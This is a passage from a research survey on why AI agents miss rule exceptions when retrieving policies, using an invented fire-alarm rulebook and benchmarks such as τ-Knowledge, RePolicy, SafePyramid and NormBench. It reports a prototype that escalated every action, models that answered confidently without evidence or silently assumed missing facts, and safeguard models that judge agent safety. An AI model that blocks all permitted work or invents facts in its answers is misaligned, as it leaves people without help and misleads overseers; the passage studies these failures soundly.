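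The result also depended on training. One version of the model, trained for longer at a higher learning rate, scored 0.63 with the designated rule and 0.15 less with retrieved text. A larger version, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.467 with the designated rule and 0.526 with BGE's top result, which would be odd if it was applying the rule. A bad search hurts a model more when the model relies more heavily on its rule, so this tolerance for wrong text may not carry over to stronger models.

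A missed exception shows up in an assistant's decisions only in cases where the exception changes the answer. An assistant that has read only clause 12 will make the right decision in every ordinary room, and also in lab 2.14 when someone is inside. It would score very well on a test made up mostly of such cases.

### Nguy's four studies

Nguy wanted an agent to compare a proposed action with its policies as vectors, and then act, hold back, or escalate the case to a person. All four studies used synthetic policies and actions. The first tested whether cosine similarity and vector length together could distinguish four kinds of relation between an action and a policy. The gain was between 0.01 and 0.06 for the three embedding models, below the 0.10 that Nguy had required in advance. The second tested three measures separately, without scaling the vectors to length 1, which would have made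 the measures equivalent. Distance was a fair guide to which policies were close to an action, and cosine was a weak guide to whether the action agreed with a policy. The dot product was a misleading measure of how serious the consequences would be.

The third study used distance to select the policies and cosine similarity to judge them. The search kept 96.8% to 99.8% of the governing policies while cutting the number to check by more than half, but only 45% to 59% of the final decisions were correct. Nguy could not tell whether the search or the judgement caused the errors.

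The fourth study compared word-overlap search with cosine-similarity search on 2,304 test actions, with 8, 32 or 128 policies available for each. The word-overlap search found all 2,880 governing-policy instances and all 984 blocking ones, while returning a median of 1.5 policies per action. The cosine-similarity search also kept the governing policies, but it had to return a median of 32 policies per action, as many as the middle-sized collections contained.

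The wording of the test made this easy for word overlap. Nguy generated the policies and the actions together and gave them fixed "route terms", words that show which policies belong with which actions, so a policy that blocked an action shared words with it. Nguy warns that the result may not hold for policies that rely on implication, unfamiliar phrasing or legal drafting.

The 984 instances also provide less evidence than 984 separate cases would, because each action appears in eight versions. There are probably about 123 separate cases. The search returned the same policies for every version of an action, which suggests that the variations did not change the route terms.

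Finding every policy did not produce good decisions. A second model labelled each retrieved policy as aligned with the action, opposed to it, ambiguous or not governing. The system escalated an action if any remaining label was ambiguous or had a probability below 0.70, and it ended up escalating all 2,304 actions.

| Correct outcome | Actions | System's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 672 | Escalate |
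| Hold | 792 | Escalate |
| Escalate | 840 | Escalate |

The system never permitted a forbidden action because it rejected every action. Giving it every available policy instead of the search results changed none of its decisions, so the difficulty in this system was interpreting the policies. Nguy, who is an inventor on pending patents for a related method, describes the result as a failure of the original idea. A stronger language model would surely interpret the policies better than this small classifier, which received three numbers per policy and none of its text.

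### Agents that search a bank's documents

Both of those experiments ran a single search. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to agents that can search any number of times. The agent works for a fictional bank with 698 linked documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, covering products, procedures and internal rules. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and requires 9.5 calls to the bank's software tools. Many of these tools are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that misses a document may be unable to act. An agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in the right state.

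Some tasks depend on a rule that works much like an exception. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card, given its recent transactions, requires the agent to cancel it. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order the customer makes them will fail.

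Shi and colleagues also ran the agents with exactly the necessary documents in the prompt, to separate how well they find documents from how well they read them. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in March 2026. In the last column, the agents searched the documents as files, with commands such as grep.

| Model | Documents supplied | Best embedding search | BM25 | Command-line search |
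|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.7 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

Having to search lowered these models' success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, even with their best method. But they also failed at least 60% of the tasks when given the right documents, so reading errors were a large part of the problem.

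Agents have improved since then. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a May 2026 update from the company behind the benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks when it could choose between BM25, embeddings and the command line. On 1 December, the highest scores in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent tester, were 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. Agents that have to search now pass more tasks than the best model in March did when it was given the documents.

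The comparison with March is not exact because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer version of the benchmark in August. In September it also dropped the test from its main index, so the ranking may lack some of the strongest recent models. The ranking has no scores for models that are given the documents, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining failures come from search.

#### What repeated search adds

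Shi and colleagues measured the share of necessary documents that appeared in the agent's context at any point in a task. Claude 4.5 Opus found 57% of them, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Both models used the same embedding search, so the difference came from the queries they wrote and when they chose to search again. An average task needs 19 documents, so even Claude 4.5 Opus missed about eight.

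Agents can do better with fewer searches. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than GPT-5.2 while making 9.1 searches per task, down from 19.4. The weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on those results, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer said something new, such as mentioning a medical emergency, which might mean that a different procedure applied.

This habit would help with some exceptions. If someone told the building assistant that a colleague was still in lab 2.14, a good agent would search for rules about people inside and would probably find clause 47. It would help less with clause 31, because nothing new happens to prompt a second search. About 23% of the failures Shi and colleagues analysed involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions, though the percentage is approximate because a language model sorted the failures into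 types. In one task, the customer asked for the account with the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed this meant a credit card.

Putting all 698 documents into the prompt did not solve the problem either. Anthropic recommends doing without retrieval for collections under 200,000 tokens, and this one is just under that limit. Yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed only about 12% of tasks with everything in the prompt, fewer than with search, even though a prompt that contains every exception has no blocking misses by definition. Newer models may do better.

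#### Supplying rules without a search

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) let agents keep notes while working on the same banking tasks. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It stored each rule with the question a future agent would be likely to ask. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 24.8% of attempts with BM25 search alone, and with the notes it passed 39.7% over four attempts at each task.

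A note like this could fix the wording problem with clause 31, because the agent would file it under fire alarms in labs instead of under "Clause 12 does not apply". But the agents repeated the same 97 tasks, so much of the gain may come from remembering earlier solutions. The method also needs a first failure to learn from, which is acceptable when the agent is handling a referral bonus but not when it controls the door of a containment lab.

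In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the bank's main procedures into the prompt in advance, including the rule about pending disputes. They compared this agent with the plain one on five lighter models and looked at the tasks that only one of the two passed. The agent with written procedures passed 42% of these tasks when both were given the right documents, and 63% when both had to search. The written procedures thus seem to make up for what the search misses. On average over all conditions, however, they did not raise the pass rate.

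The agents were also supposed to verify a customer's identity before changing an account. Lim and colleagues first tried to enforce this with a control program that moved the agent through fixed phases, but the program could misidentify the phase and let an unauthorized change through. They then attached the check to the tools that change accounts, and none of the 467 changes that followed was unauthorized. A blocking rule that covers every action of one type therefore doesn't have to depend on retrieval, provided someone has identified the rule beforehand.

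### Learning to select a policy

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a safeguard model to choose the right policy. The model reads the complete record of what another agent did and judges whether it was safe. It first sees a short description of the scope of each policy in a library of 30 policies with 358 clauses. It then requests up to five policies, reads them in full and gives its verdict.

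Training began with worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for requesting the reference policy, reaching the correct verdict and using the right output format. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the model requested the reference policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%, and the average number of policies it requested rose from 1.9 to 3.2. The reward didn't penalize extra requests, so part of the improvement may come from requesting more policies. However, the model rarely chose the decoy policies that Jiang and colleagues had added, which suggests that it wasn't choosing at random.

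| Policies in the library | Reference policy requested | Average F1 for detecting unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.4% | 86.1 |
| 40 | | 88.1 |
| 50 | 97.1% | 87.9 |

A larger library made selecting policies slightly harder but improved detection slightly. Training without the selection step gave an F1 of 85.8, compared with 88.2 for the complete system, so learning to choose policies seems to help. However, reinforcement learning lowered the score on one of the six benchmarks from 72.2 to 62.8.

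These selection rates are far above the 7% that Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein measured, but the selection task here is much easier. The scope descriptions exist to guide selection, the library is small, and the wrong policies mostly concern unrelated operations. A rule and its exception, however, concern the same operation, and the safeguard would need to select both.

Jiang and colleagues assume that each case has one reference policy and that the library contains it. The reward is therefore the same whether or not the model also requests a second policy that overrides the first. They leave conflicts and combinations of policies to future work. The way their library groups rules should help with exceptions, though. Each policy gathers the requirements for a whole class of operations, about twelve clauses on average, so an exception written into the same policy is retrieved with its rule.

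### Counting the exceptions a search misses

None of these tests isolates exceptions. The refusals in the τ-bench study may be based on ordinary prohibitions, and Nguy counts blocking policies whether or not they are exceptions to another policy. τ-Knowledge gives a single pass or fail for a task with many documents, and RePolicy's reward uses only one policy per case.

A suitable test would use cases in which an exception changes the answer and count how often the search returns the rule without it:

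$$\text{exception miss rate} = \frac{\text{cases with the rule but not its exception}}{\text{cases with the rule}} .$$

Separate recall figures for rules and exceptions cannot replace this count. Suppose that over 100 such cases a search returns the rule in 90 and the exception in 60. The agent then has the rule without its exception in 30 to 40 cases, depending on how the misses overlap. The miss rate is therefore 33% to 44% of the cases where the search returned the rule, although recall over rules and exceptions together is 75%.

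The test should also include each exception in two versions, one that restates the situation and one that only cites a clause number. The results would show whether a plain search fails mainly on the second version, and how much following links narrows the gap.

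## What models do when the exception is missing and when it is in view

A search that misses an exception does no harm if the model notices the gap and stops to ask. A pointer in the retrieved text, such as "Subject to clause 31", would reveal the gap, but clause 12 has none and reads the same whether or not an exception exists.

One building could use the invented rulebook while another uses a rulebook that has clause 12 but no exceptions to it. If the search returns only clause 12 in both buildings, the two assistants see the same text and have no basis for acting differently. But the assistant should release the lock on the empty lab only in the second building. A model that reads better cannot fix this, because neither assistant sees the exceptions that distinguish the two rulebooks.

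The assistant can still use general knowledge, such as that containment labs often have special fire rules. Let $p$ be the chance that an unseen exception reverses the answer, $c_e$ the cost of acting on the wrong rule, and $c_a$ the cost of asking a person first. Acting at once is cheaper on average only if

$$p\, c_e < c_a .$$

If one case in fifty has such an exception, and a wrong release is a hundred times as bad as a call to the safety officer, the assistant should always call. But it would then also call in the other 49 cases, and during a fire the delay may itself be very harmful.

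### Withholding one of two linked provisions

When a provision does refer to missing text, researchers can test whether models notice the gap. Chae and colleagues did this in the second half of SearchFireSafety, their benchmark on Korean fire-safety law. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of provisions in which the first leaves a detail to the second. One question is about which definition of floor area to use to decide whether a storey is windowless, and only the second provision contains that definition. Chae and colleagues removed 1,076 questions that a reader could answer from the first provision alone, leaving 3,395.

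Each model answered with no provisions, with both, and with only the first. In the last condition, the prompt included the option "Cannot be determined with the given information" and an instruction to choose it if the evidence was insufficient. Only that option counted as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No provisions | Both provisions | First provision only |
|---|---|---|---|
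| Exaone 3.5, 7.8 billion parameters | 58.4 | 81.7 | 52.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X, 14 billion | 65.1 | 84.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 56.3 | 79.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 60.5 | 86.1 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 85.2 | 72.1 |

The four open models gave a definite answer about half the time when they should have abstained. How well a model answered was a poor guide to how well it abstained. HyperCLOVA X was the second-best open model when it had both provisions and the worst when one was missing.

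Some of the answers counted as failures were probably correct statements of the law. The models chose the right option 56% to 67% of the time without any provisions, so they remembered or could guess much of the material, but a model that gave the true definition from memory was still marked wrong. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does not treat a definite verdict given without evidence as a clear error. Marking such answers wrong does suit tests on a company rulebook, because a model has normally never seen one in training.

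Chae and colleagues also trained both Qwen3 models further on legal text. Accuracy rose when the models had both provisions or neither, but fell when only the second was missing. Training a model on a body of rules to make it more reliable may therefore make it less likely to report that a provision is missing.

All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and later results are mixed. *EidosDoc* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for semi-structured documents, reports that GPT-4o correctly refused in 94% of cases with insufficient evidence when the prompt told it to say "Not enough information". A simpler check, which refuses whenever the reranker's scores are low, reached 98%. But that check only catches evidence that has little to do with the question. Clause 12 matches the lock query closely, so a reranker would score it highly and the check would not trigger a refusal.

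*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) distinguishes missing evidence from misleading evidence. In its misleading condition, small models received five passages, one of which had a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. Clause 12 without clause 31 is closer to misleading evidence, because it is on topic, plausible and wrong for the empty lab.

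*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which tests models on legal questions whose correct authority is missing from the options, reports that earlier studies found models keep choosing an option even when every one is wrong. Part of the cause may be that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Training for reasoning may add to the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which such training lowered abstention by 24% on average.

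It also cites a finding that, 41.1% of the time, models silently filled in facts the user had left out. This would cause errors even if the search were perfect, because an assistant that has all four provisions but assumes that the lab is empty makes the same mistake as one that never found clause 47.

Training can also work in the other direction. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) converts legal question-answering benchmarks into pairs of better and worse responses, then uses them to train a model to judge whether the supplied text supports an answer well enough. This may help when the text refers to a missing clause. When clause 12 is supplied alone, training could at most teach a model to suspect, in general, that rules of this kind have exceptions.

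### A release threshold with a statistical guarantee

Instead of relying on a model to abstain, a developer can score each claim and withhold those below a threshold. LabourCrew, the system that Faria and colleagues built for the Bangladesh Labour Act, gives each claim $c$ the score

$$\text{trust}(c) = 0.35\,v + 0.25\,f + 0.20\,p + 0.20\,\gamma .$$

Here $v$ is the share of cited passages that are in the retrieved evidence, and $f$ is the share of quotations that match their passage word for word. The term $p$ reflects how the search found the passages, and $\gamma$ is the self-reported confidence of the model arguing the claim.

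To set the threshold $\tau$, a legal reviewer labels a set of $n$ claims as faithful or unfaithful. The system then uses the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha ,$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the share of the labelled claims that are unfaithful but score at least $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case, in which the next claim is also a false acceptance. With 99 labelled claims and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine unfaithful ones, because $(9+1)/100$ is exactly 10%. With fewer than nine labelled claims, no threshold qualifies and the system rejects everything.

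This method, conformal risk control, guarantees that the expected rate of false acceptances is at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of scores. It requires the labelled claims and future claims to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of cases. In the experiment, the rate was 8.1% with the threshold and 14.7% when a language model decided which claims to accept. Faria and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that the labelled claims are representative of later questions.

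The score contains no term for completeness. Suppose the assistant claims that it must release the lock on lab 2.14 and quotes clause 12 accurately, so $v$ and $f$ are both 1. If $p$ is also 1 and the model's confidence is 0.9, the claim scores 0.98. It would score the same in a building where clause 12 has no exceptions, so a threshold high enough to remove the wrong claim would also remove the correct one. A separate auditor in LabourCrew looks for missing links and can request another search, but its findings do not change the score. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a well-cited claim can still be wrong.

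The guarantee could cover missed exceptions if the reviewer labelled claims that ignore an exception as unfaithful. Even then, it would limit only the average rate of unfaithful claims. If exceptions decided 5% of claims, the system could get all of those wrong and still stay within the 10% limit.

The experiment also provides little evidence about abstention, since the system released an opinion for 99% of the 500 questions. One accepted claim is enough for release. Another safeguard limits the models that argue for the worker and the employer to citing text that the search has already returned. This cut unsupported claims from 6.4% to 1.2%, but it also prevents the model arguing for the employer from raising an exception that the search missed.

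### Changing an answer after reading the exception

When the search finds the exception, the model still has to adjust its answer to account for it. An agent that searches repeatedly may read the rule first, reach a conclusion, and find the exception several steps later.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this situation with 900 generated conversations about invented things, such as "Kitylu", so that models could not answer from memory. A model first receives some general rules and says whether a conclusion follows. It then gets new facts one at a time and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" after each. In the conversations about default rules, it also says whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

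Most models handled new facts that confirmed an answer much better than facts that defeated it. When GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" to a question about default rules and a new fact defeated that answer, it gave the right new answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so 20.3% of the time, even though it correctly labelled 95.4% of the same facts as weakening the conclusion. Some of the errors may be partial revisions, because changing "yes" to "unknown" also counted as wrong when the correct answer was "no".

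The problem is smaller in some models, and reasoning before answering can reduce it. Gemma 4 31B was only 9 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on confirming ones. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 67 points when it answered directly and 1 point when it could reason first. GPT-5.1's gap also shrank, from 94 points to 25, in conversations about properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories. Agents that control anything important should therefore reason before they answer, and it is probably safer for them to work out the answer again from all the clauses than to amend an earlier answer.

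### Identifying which clause defeats which

A model that accepts a clause as an exception must also work out what it is an exception to. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark NormBench, the source of the rule texts in *From Statute to Control Flow*, to test this. Its 2,290 provisions include 500 English translations of Chinese provisions in the same set. For each provision, a model must produce a tree that shows every rule with its conditions and exceptions and links each part to the exact words in the text. Six legally trained annotators corrected trees drafted by a language model. In an audit of 200 drafts, 120 needed structural correction.

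Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark to detect what they call silent scope omission, in which a model applies a general rule and drops a nested exception without any sign that it has done so. Two of their metrics separate finding a defeater from placing it correctly. Defeater recall is the share of defeaters that the model finds in passages that contain at least one. The attachment score, Edge-F1, compares the links in the model's tree with those in the correct tree. With precision $P$, the share of the model's links that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of the correct links that it drew,

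$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

Suppose clauses 12, 31 and 47 were one provision. If we count only the links between clauses, the correct tree has one from clause 31 to clause 12 and one from clause 47 to clause 31. A model that finds both defeaters but attaches clause 47 to clause 12 has 100% defeater recall. Its link precision and recall are both 0.5, so its attachment score is also 0.5. Nothing in its tree overrides clause 31, so an assistant that followed the tree would leave a person locked in the lab.

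| Model | Defeater recall | Attachment, no exception | Attachment, one layer | Attachment, nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The leading models missed between 36% and 45% of the defeaters in the text they were given. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a recall of 54.5%. A looser version of recall hides these misses because it also includes passages without defeaters. A small trained parser scored 84% on the looser version and 2% on the strict one.

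The attachment scores are low even for provisions without exceptions, partly because a link counts only if it has the right label and connects the right words. Human annotators agreed on the exact pattern of exceptions in 66% of cases before they discussed their differences. A score of 0.22 therefore does not mean that a model misunderstands four rules out of five.

GPT-5.2's attachment score was about two thirds lower on provisions with nested exceptions than on those with no exception. Chen and colleagues compared provisions of similar length and concluded that the nesting, not the amount of text, caused the decline. The models often produced the right overall pattern of exceptions to exceptions but attached it to the wrong words.

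Translation can also change the result. When models parsed the same provision in Chinese and in English, the two trees often differed on which clause defeated which. In some cases, a proviso clearly belonged to the exception before it in the Chinese text but became an independent condition in the English version. An agent that serves offices in both languages could therefore follow different rules in each.

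Models made for legal work did much worse than general ones. ChatLaw found fewer than 1% of the defeaters and LawGPT about 7%. A model made for legal work therefore can't be assumed to handle exceptions, though legal training may not be the cause of these failures, since both models are less capable overall. The general models in the table date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

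### Applying a whole policy

NormBench tests whether a model can describe the structure of a rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can apply a complete policy to a case. It has 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The model reads a conversation and a policy and lists every rule the chatbot broke.

At the first level, the model can judge every rule separately. The second level adds exception rules, which waive other rules in stated circumstances, and conditional rules, which make other rules stricter. In one conversation, pressure from an editor and an approaching deadline trigger an exception that waives a privacy rule. The exception also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until there is legal clearance. The chatbot does not, so it breaks the exception rule instead of the privacy rule.

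The second-level policies average 29 rules, and policy and conversation together total about 2,800 tokens, so neither retrieval nor prompt length is an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 |
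| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the exceptions and conditions, but some of it comes from the longer policies. If a model judges each of $K$ rules correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability $a^K$. GPT-5.5's scores imply an $a$ of about 96.2% at the first level, with 16 rules on average, and 96.4% at the second, with 29, so its average accuracy per rule hardly changed. By the same estimate, Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.9%, and Grok 4.3's fell from 96.1% to 94.4%.

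Exceptions were still the largest source of errors for most models, though they make up about a fifth of the rules at the second level. A common mistake was to notice one phrase that resembled an exception's condition, overlook other details that ruled it out, and apply the exception. The building assistant, for example, might read that a colleague had been in lab 2.14 that morning and treat the colleague as "known to be inside". In the lockout standard, the same mistake would exempt an adjustment that is not routine and expose the worker to a live machine. An agent that always finds its exceptions has more opportunities to make this kind of error.

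How the policy was presented made a large difference. In a second test, the models judged one rule at a time and received the relevant parts of the policy, already organised. GPT-5.5's score at the second level rose from 35.3% to 51.5%, and that of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to enforce policies, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. At the first level, where there are no exceptions to connect, GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. The benefit seems to come largely from seeing each rule together with the rules that affect it. The drawback is that the model must run once per rule.

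More computation also helped. On a sample of the cases, Claude Opus 4.7's second-level score rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it worked as an agent inside Claude Code, where it could break the task into steps and check them. At a third level, which restates the policies in a fictional vocabulary, no model got more than 14% of the lists exactly right. Company rulebooks rarely use such unfamiliar vocabulary, but many have their own terms.

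Language models produced all the conversations, policies and labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time, but some labels may still be wrong, so some of the recorded errors may be correct judgements. The measure is also strict, because a model fails the whole case if it gets one of the 29 rules wrong.

### Retrieved passages compared with the full text

SafePyramid's policies, like many company rulebooks, are short enough to supply in full. Without retrieval, no exception is missing, but the model has to pick out the relevant text itself, which proved difficult in τ-Knowledge.

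*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) compared the two approaches on five confidentiality agreements and 95 company guidelines on what such agreements should contain. GPT-4.1 decided whether each agreement complied with each guideline, for a total of 475 combinations. It received either the whole agreement or only a few paragraphs chosen by an embedding model or by GPT-4.1 itself. The ranges cover four prompt styles, and F1 measures how well the model detected non-compliance.

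| Text from the agreement | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 paragraph, chosen by embeddings | 27.5–31.3 |
| 5 paragraphs, chosen by embeddings | 36.5–38.4 |
| 1 paragraph, chosen by GPT-4.1 | 35.4–38.5 |
| 3 paragraphs, chosen by GPT-4.1 | 40.5–42.5 |
| 5 paragraphs, chosen by GPT-4.1 | 39.4–42.3 |
| Whole agreement | 42.2–42.9 |

Embedding search lost useful text. Three paragraphs chosen by a language model worked about as well as the whole agreement, but neither gave good results. With the whole agreement, at most about half of the violations the model reported were real. The same model reached an F1 of 73.7% when it only answered narrow factual questions and software applied the guidelines, so the agreements contained enough information to do better.

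In this experiment, the search chose only among paragraphs of the agreement, so it retrieved facts rather than rules. The relevant guideline was always in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail with all the relevant text available, but it does not measure the harm from a missing exception.

*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) varied the rules supplied to models. The models wrote full legal opinions on 81 cases like those set in German state examinations, using statutes found by different search methods. The best search method found nearly three times as many of the needed provisions as the worst, yet no method raised a model's score by more than 4.1 points out of 100. With 91% of the needed provisions supplied, the gain was still only 2 to 6 points.

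Models that could recite statutes from memory tended to write much better opinions. Across 32 models working without a search, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92. Stronger models may be better at both tasks, but models that already know the statutes also have less to gain from a search. Knowing the statutes would not help with a private rulebook. An opinion of several thousand words can also score well despite missing one exception, but the same mistake would make the assistant's decision about a door wrong.

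Some developers respond to the problems of long prompts by supplying less text. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a system for regulatory compliance, reports that the proportion of relevant evidence mattered more than the amount of text, and recommends that developers "compress aggressively". This is risky for exceptions. Summarizing clause 12 and its exceptions as "release locks in a fire" would be accurate for nearly every room but wrong for the few that the exceptions cover. A system that compresses text should keep each exception, its conditions and the reference to its rule word for word.

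An agent with the full rulebook must also keep track of the exceptions while it works. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, in which the agent must still apply details from a long policy document dozens of tool calls after reading them. An agent could read clause 31 at the start of a shift and have lost track of it by the time the alarm sounds. Looking up the exceptions again just before each important action would reduce this risk, even when the whole rulebook is already in the prompt.

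### Errors that better retrieval could remove

Suppose a search returns a rule in 90 cases where an exception changes the answer. In 60 of them, the search also returns the exception, and the model applies it correctly 80% of the time. In the other 30, the model is given only the rule and always follows it.

| | Correct decisions out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Current search, current reading | 48 |
| Perfect search, current reading | 72 |
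| Current search, perfect reading | 60 |
| Perfect search, perfect reading | 90 |

Only better search can fully fix the problem when the retrieved text does not mention the exception. A stronger model with the current search would still be wrong in the 30 cases where it has only clause 12. If a retrieved clause refers to a missing clause or schedule, however, link-following can fetch that text without relying on the model to detect that it is missing.

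Retrieval can also reduce some reading errors. SafePyramid's results suggest that a system should return a rule and its exceptions together, with a note of which clause overrides which. If a person has checked the note, the model no longer has to work out, for example, that clause 47 overrides clause 31 and not clause 12.

But no search can make a model revise an earlier conclusion, or stop it from assuming that a lab is empty or applying an exception to a case that only resembles the one described. A developer can estimate how common these errors are by rerunning failed cases with all the governing clauses supplied by hand. Any cases that still fail do so because of errors in reading or reasoning. The developer should run this test twice, first with the clauses in their original order and then with each rule grouped with its exceptions, because a model that succeeds only with the grouped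 version still needs someone to organise the rules.

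## Rules translated into executable logic

A developer who organises the rules in advance can also turn them into a program. The software then works out which clause prevails, and a language model, if the system uses one, mainly supplies the facts. A program that contains clauses 12, 31 and 47 applies all three at every alarm, though translating them into code correctly is the hard part.

### Three ways to encode an exception

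*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of a citizenship statute into rules that a computer could run. It relied on negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it. Parts of the statute already work this way. For example, an abandoned newborn found in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", and a program can apply the same rule until someone supplies evidence to the contrary.

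The invented rulebook needs two rules, in which `:-` means "if":

```
release(Room) :- alarm, not exempt(Room).
exempt(Room)  :- listed(Room), not inside(Room).
```

During an alarm, the program tries to prove that the room is exempt. The proof fails for an ordinary office, which isn't on the list, and for lab 2.14 with someone inside, so the program releases the lock in both cases. For an empty lab the proof succeeds, and the lock stays shut. The code is short, but it merges clauses 31 and 47 into one line, which makes it harder to compare with the rulebook.

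Kifer and Swift (2026), in *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*, describe a language that keeps the clauses separate. Each rule has a label, and further statements rank the labels:

```
@{clause12} release(?Room) :- alarm, room(?Room).
@{clause31} \neg release(?Room) :- listed(?Room).
@{clause47} release(?Room) :- inside(?Room).
\overrides(clause31, clause12).
\overrides(clause47, clause31).
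```

Here `\neg` marks the opposite conclusion, that the assistant should not release the lock. ErgoAI implicitly adds to every labelled rule the condition that no other rule defeats it, and tests this condition by negation as failure. It can also cancel a rule without concluding the opposite, which fits clause 31 better because the clause only removes a duty.

A missing override statement can be dangerous. Under ErgoAI's default settings, two contradictory rules with no ranking defeat each other, and neither conclusion holds. Without the last line, clauses 31 and 47 would defeat each other whenever someone was inside lab 2.14. In Kifer and Swift's simplified version of these settings, clause 31 would still defeat clause 12, so the lock would stay shut with a person in the room. Under another ErgoAI setting, both contradictory conclusions would hold.

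Catala, a language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, follows Lawsky's proposal to model statutes in default logic. The programmer attaches each exception to the rule it limits, and a compiler turns the result into ordinary code. In simplified notation, the rulebook becomes

$$\big\langle\,\langle\,\langle\;\mid \text{Inside} : \text{Release}\,\rangle \mid \text{Listed} : \text{Keep locked}\,\rangle \mid \text{Alarm} : \text{Release}\,\big\rangle .$$

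Within each pair of brackets, any exceptions are to the left of the bar, and a condition and its result are to the right. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If one of them gives a result, the program returns it, and if none does, the program checks the condition on the right. If two exceptions to the same rule both give results, the program stops with an error, so someone has to decide which exception takes priority.

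### When nobody knows who is inside

Suppose the alarm is sounding in lab 2.14 and the assistant has no information about whether anyone is there.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Negation as failure, as above | Keep locked |
| Negation as failure, with a lab exempt only if someone has shown it to be empty | Release |
| ErgoAI, as above | Keep locked |
| Catala | No answer until someone enters a value for "Inside" |

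Clause 47 applies only if a person is "known" to be inside, so on a literal reading the lab stays locked. Replacing `not inside(Room)` with `shown_empty(Room)` reverses the result, and a programmer could easily choose between the two conditions without noticing that the choice decides what happens to a person nobody has reported.

ErgoAI has a third truth value, "undefined", which arises mainly when rules depend on each other's negation in a loop or when the system cuts a search short. A missing fact does not normally produce it. Catala requires an input, so it does not silently treat a missing fact as false, but an operator who enters "no" when they have no information makes the same assumption.

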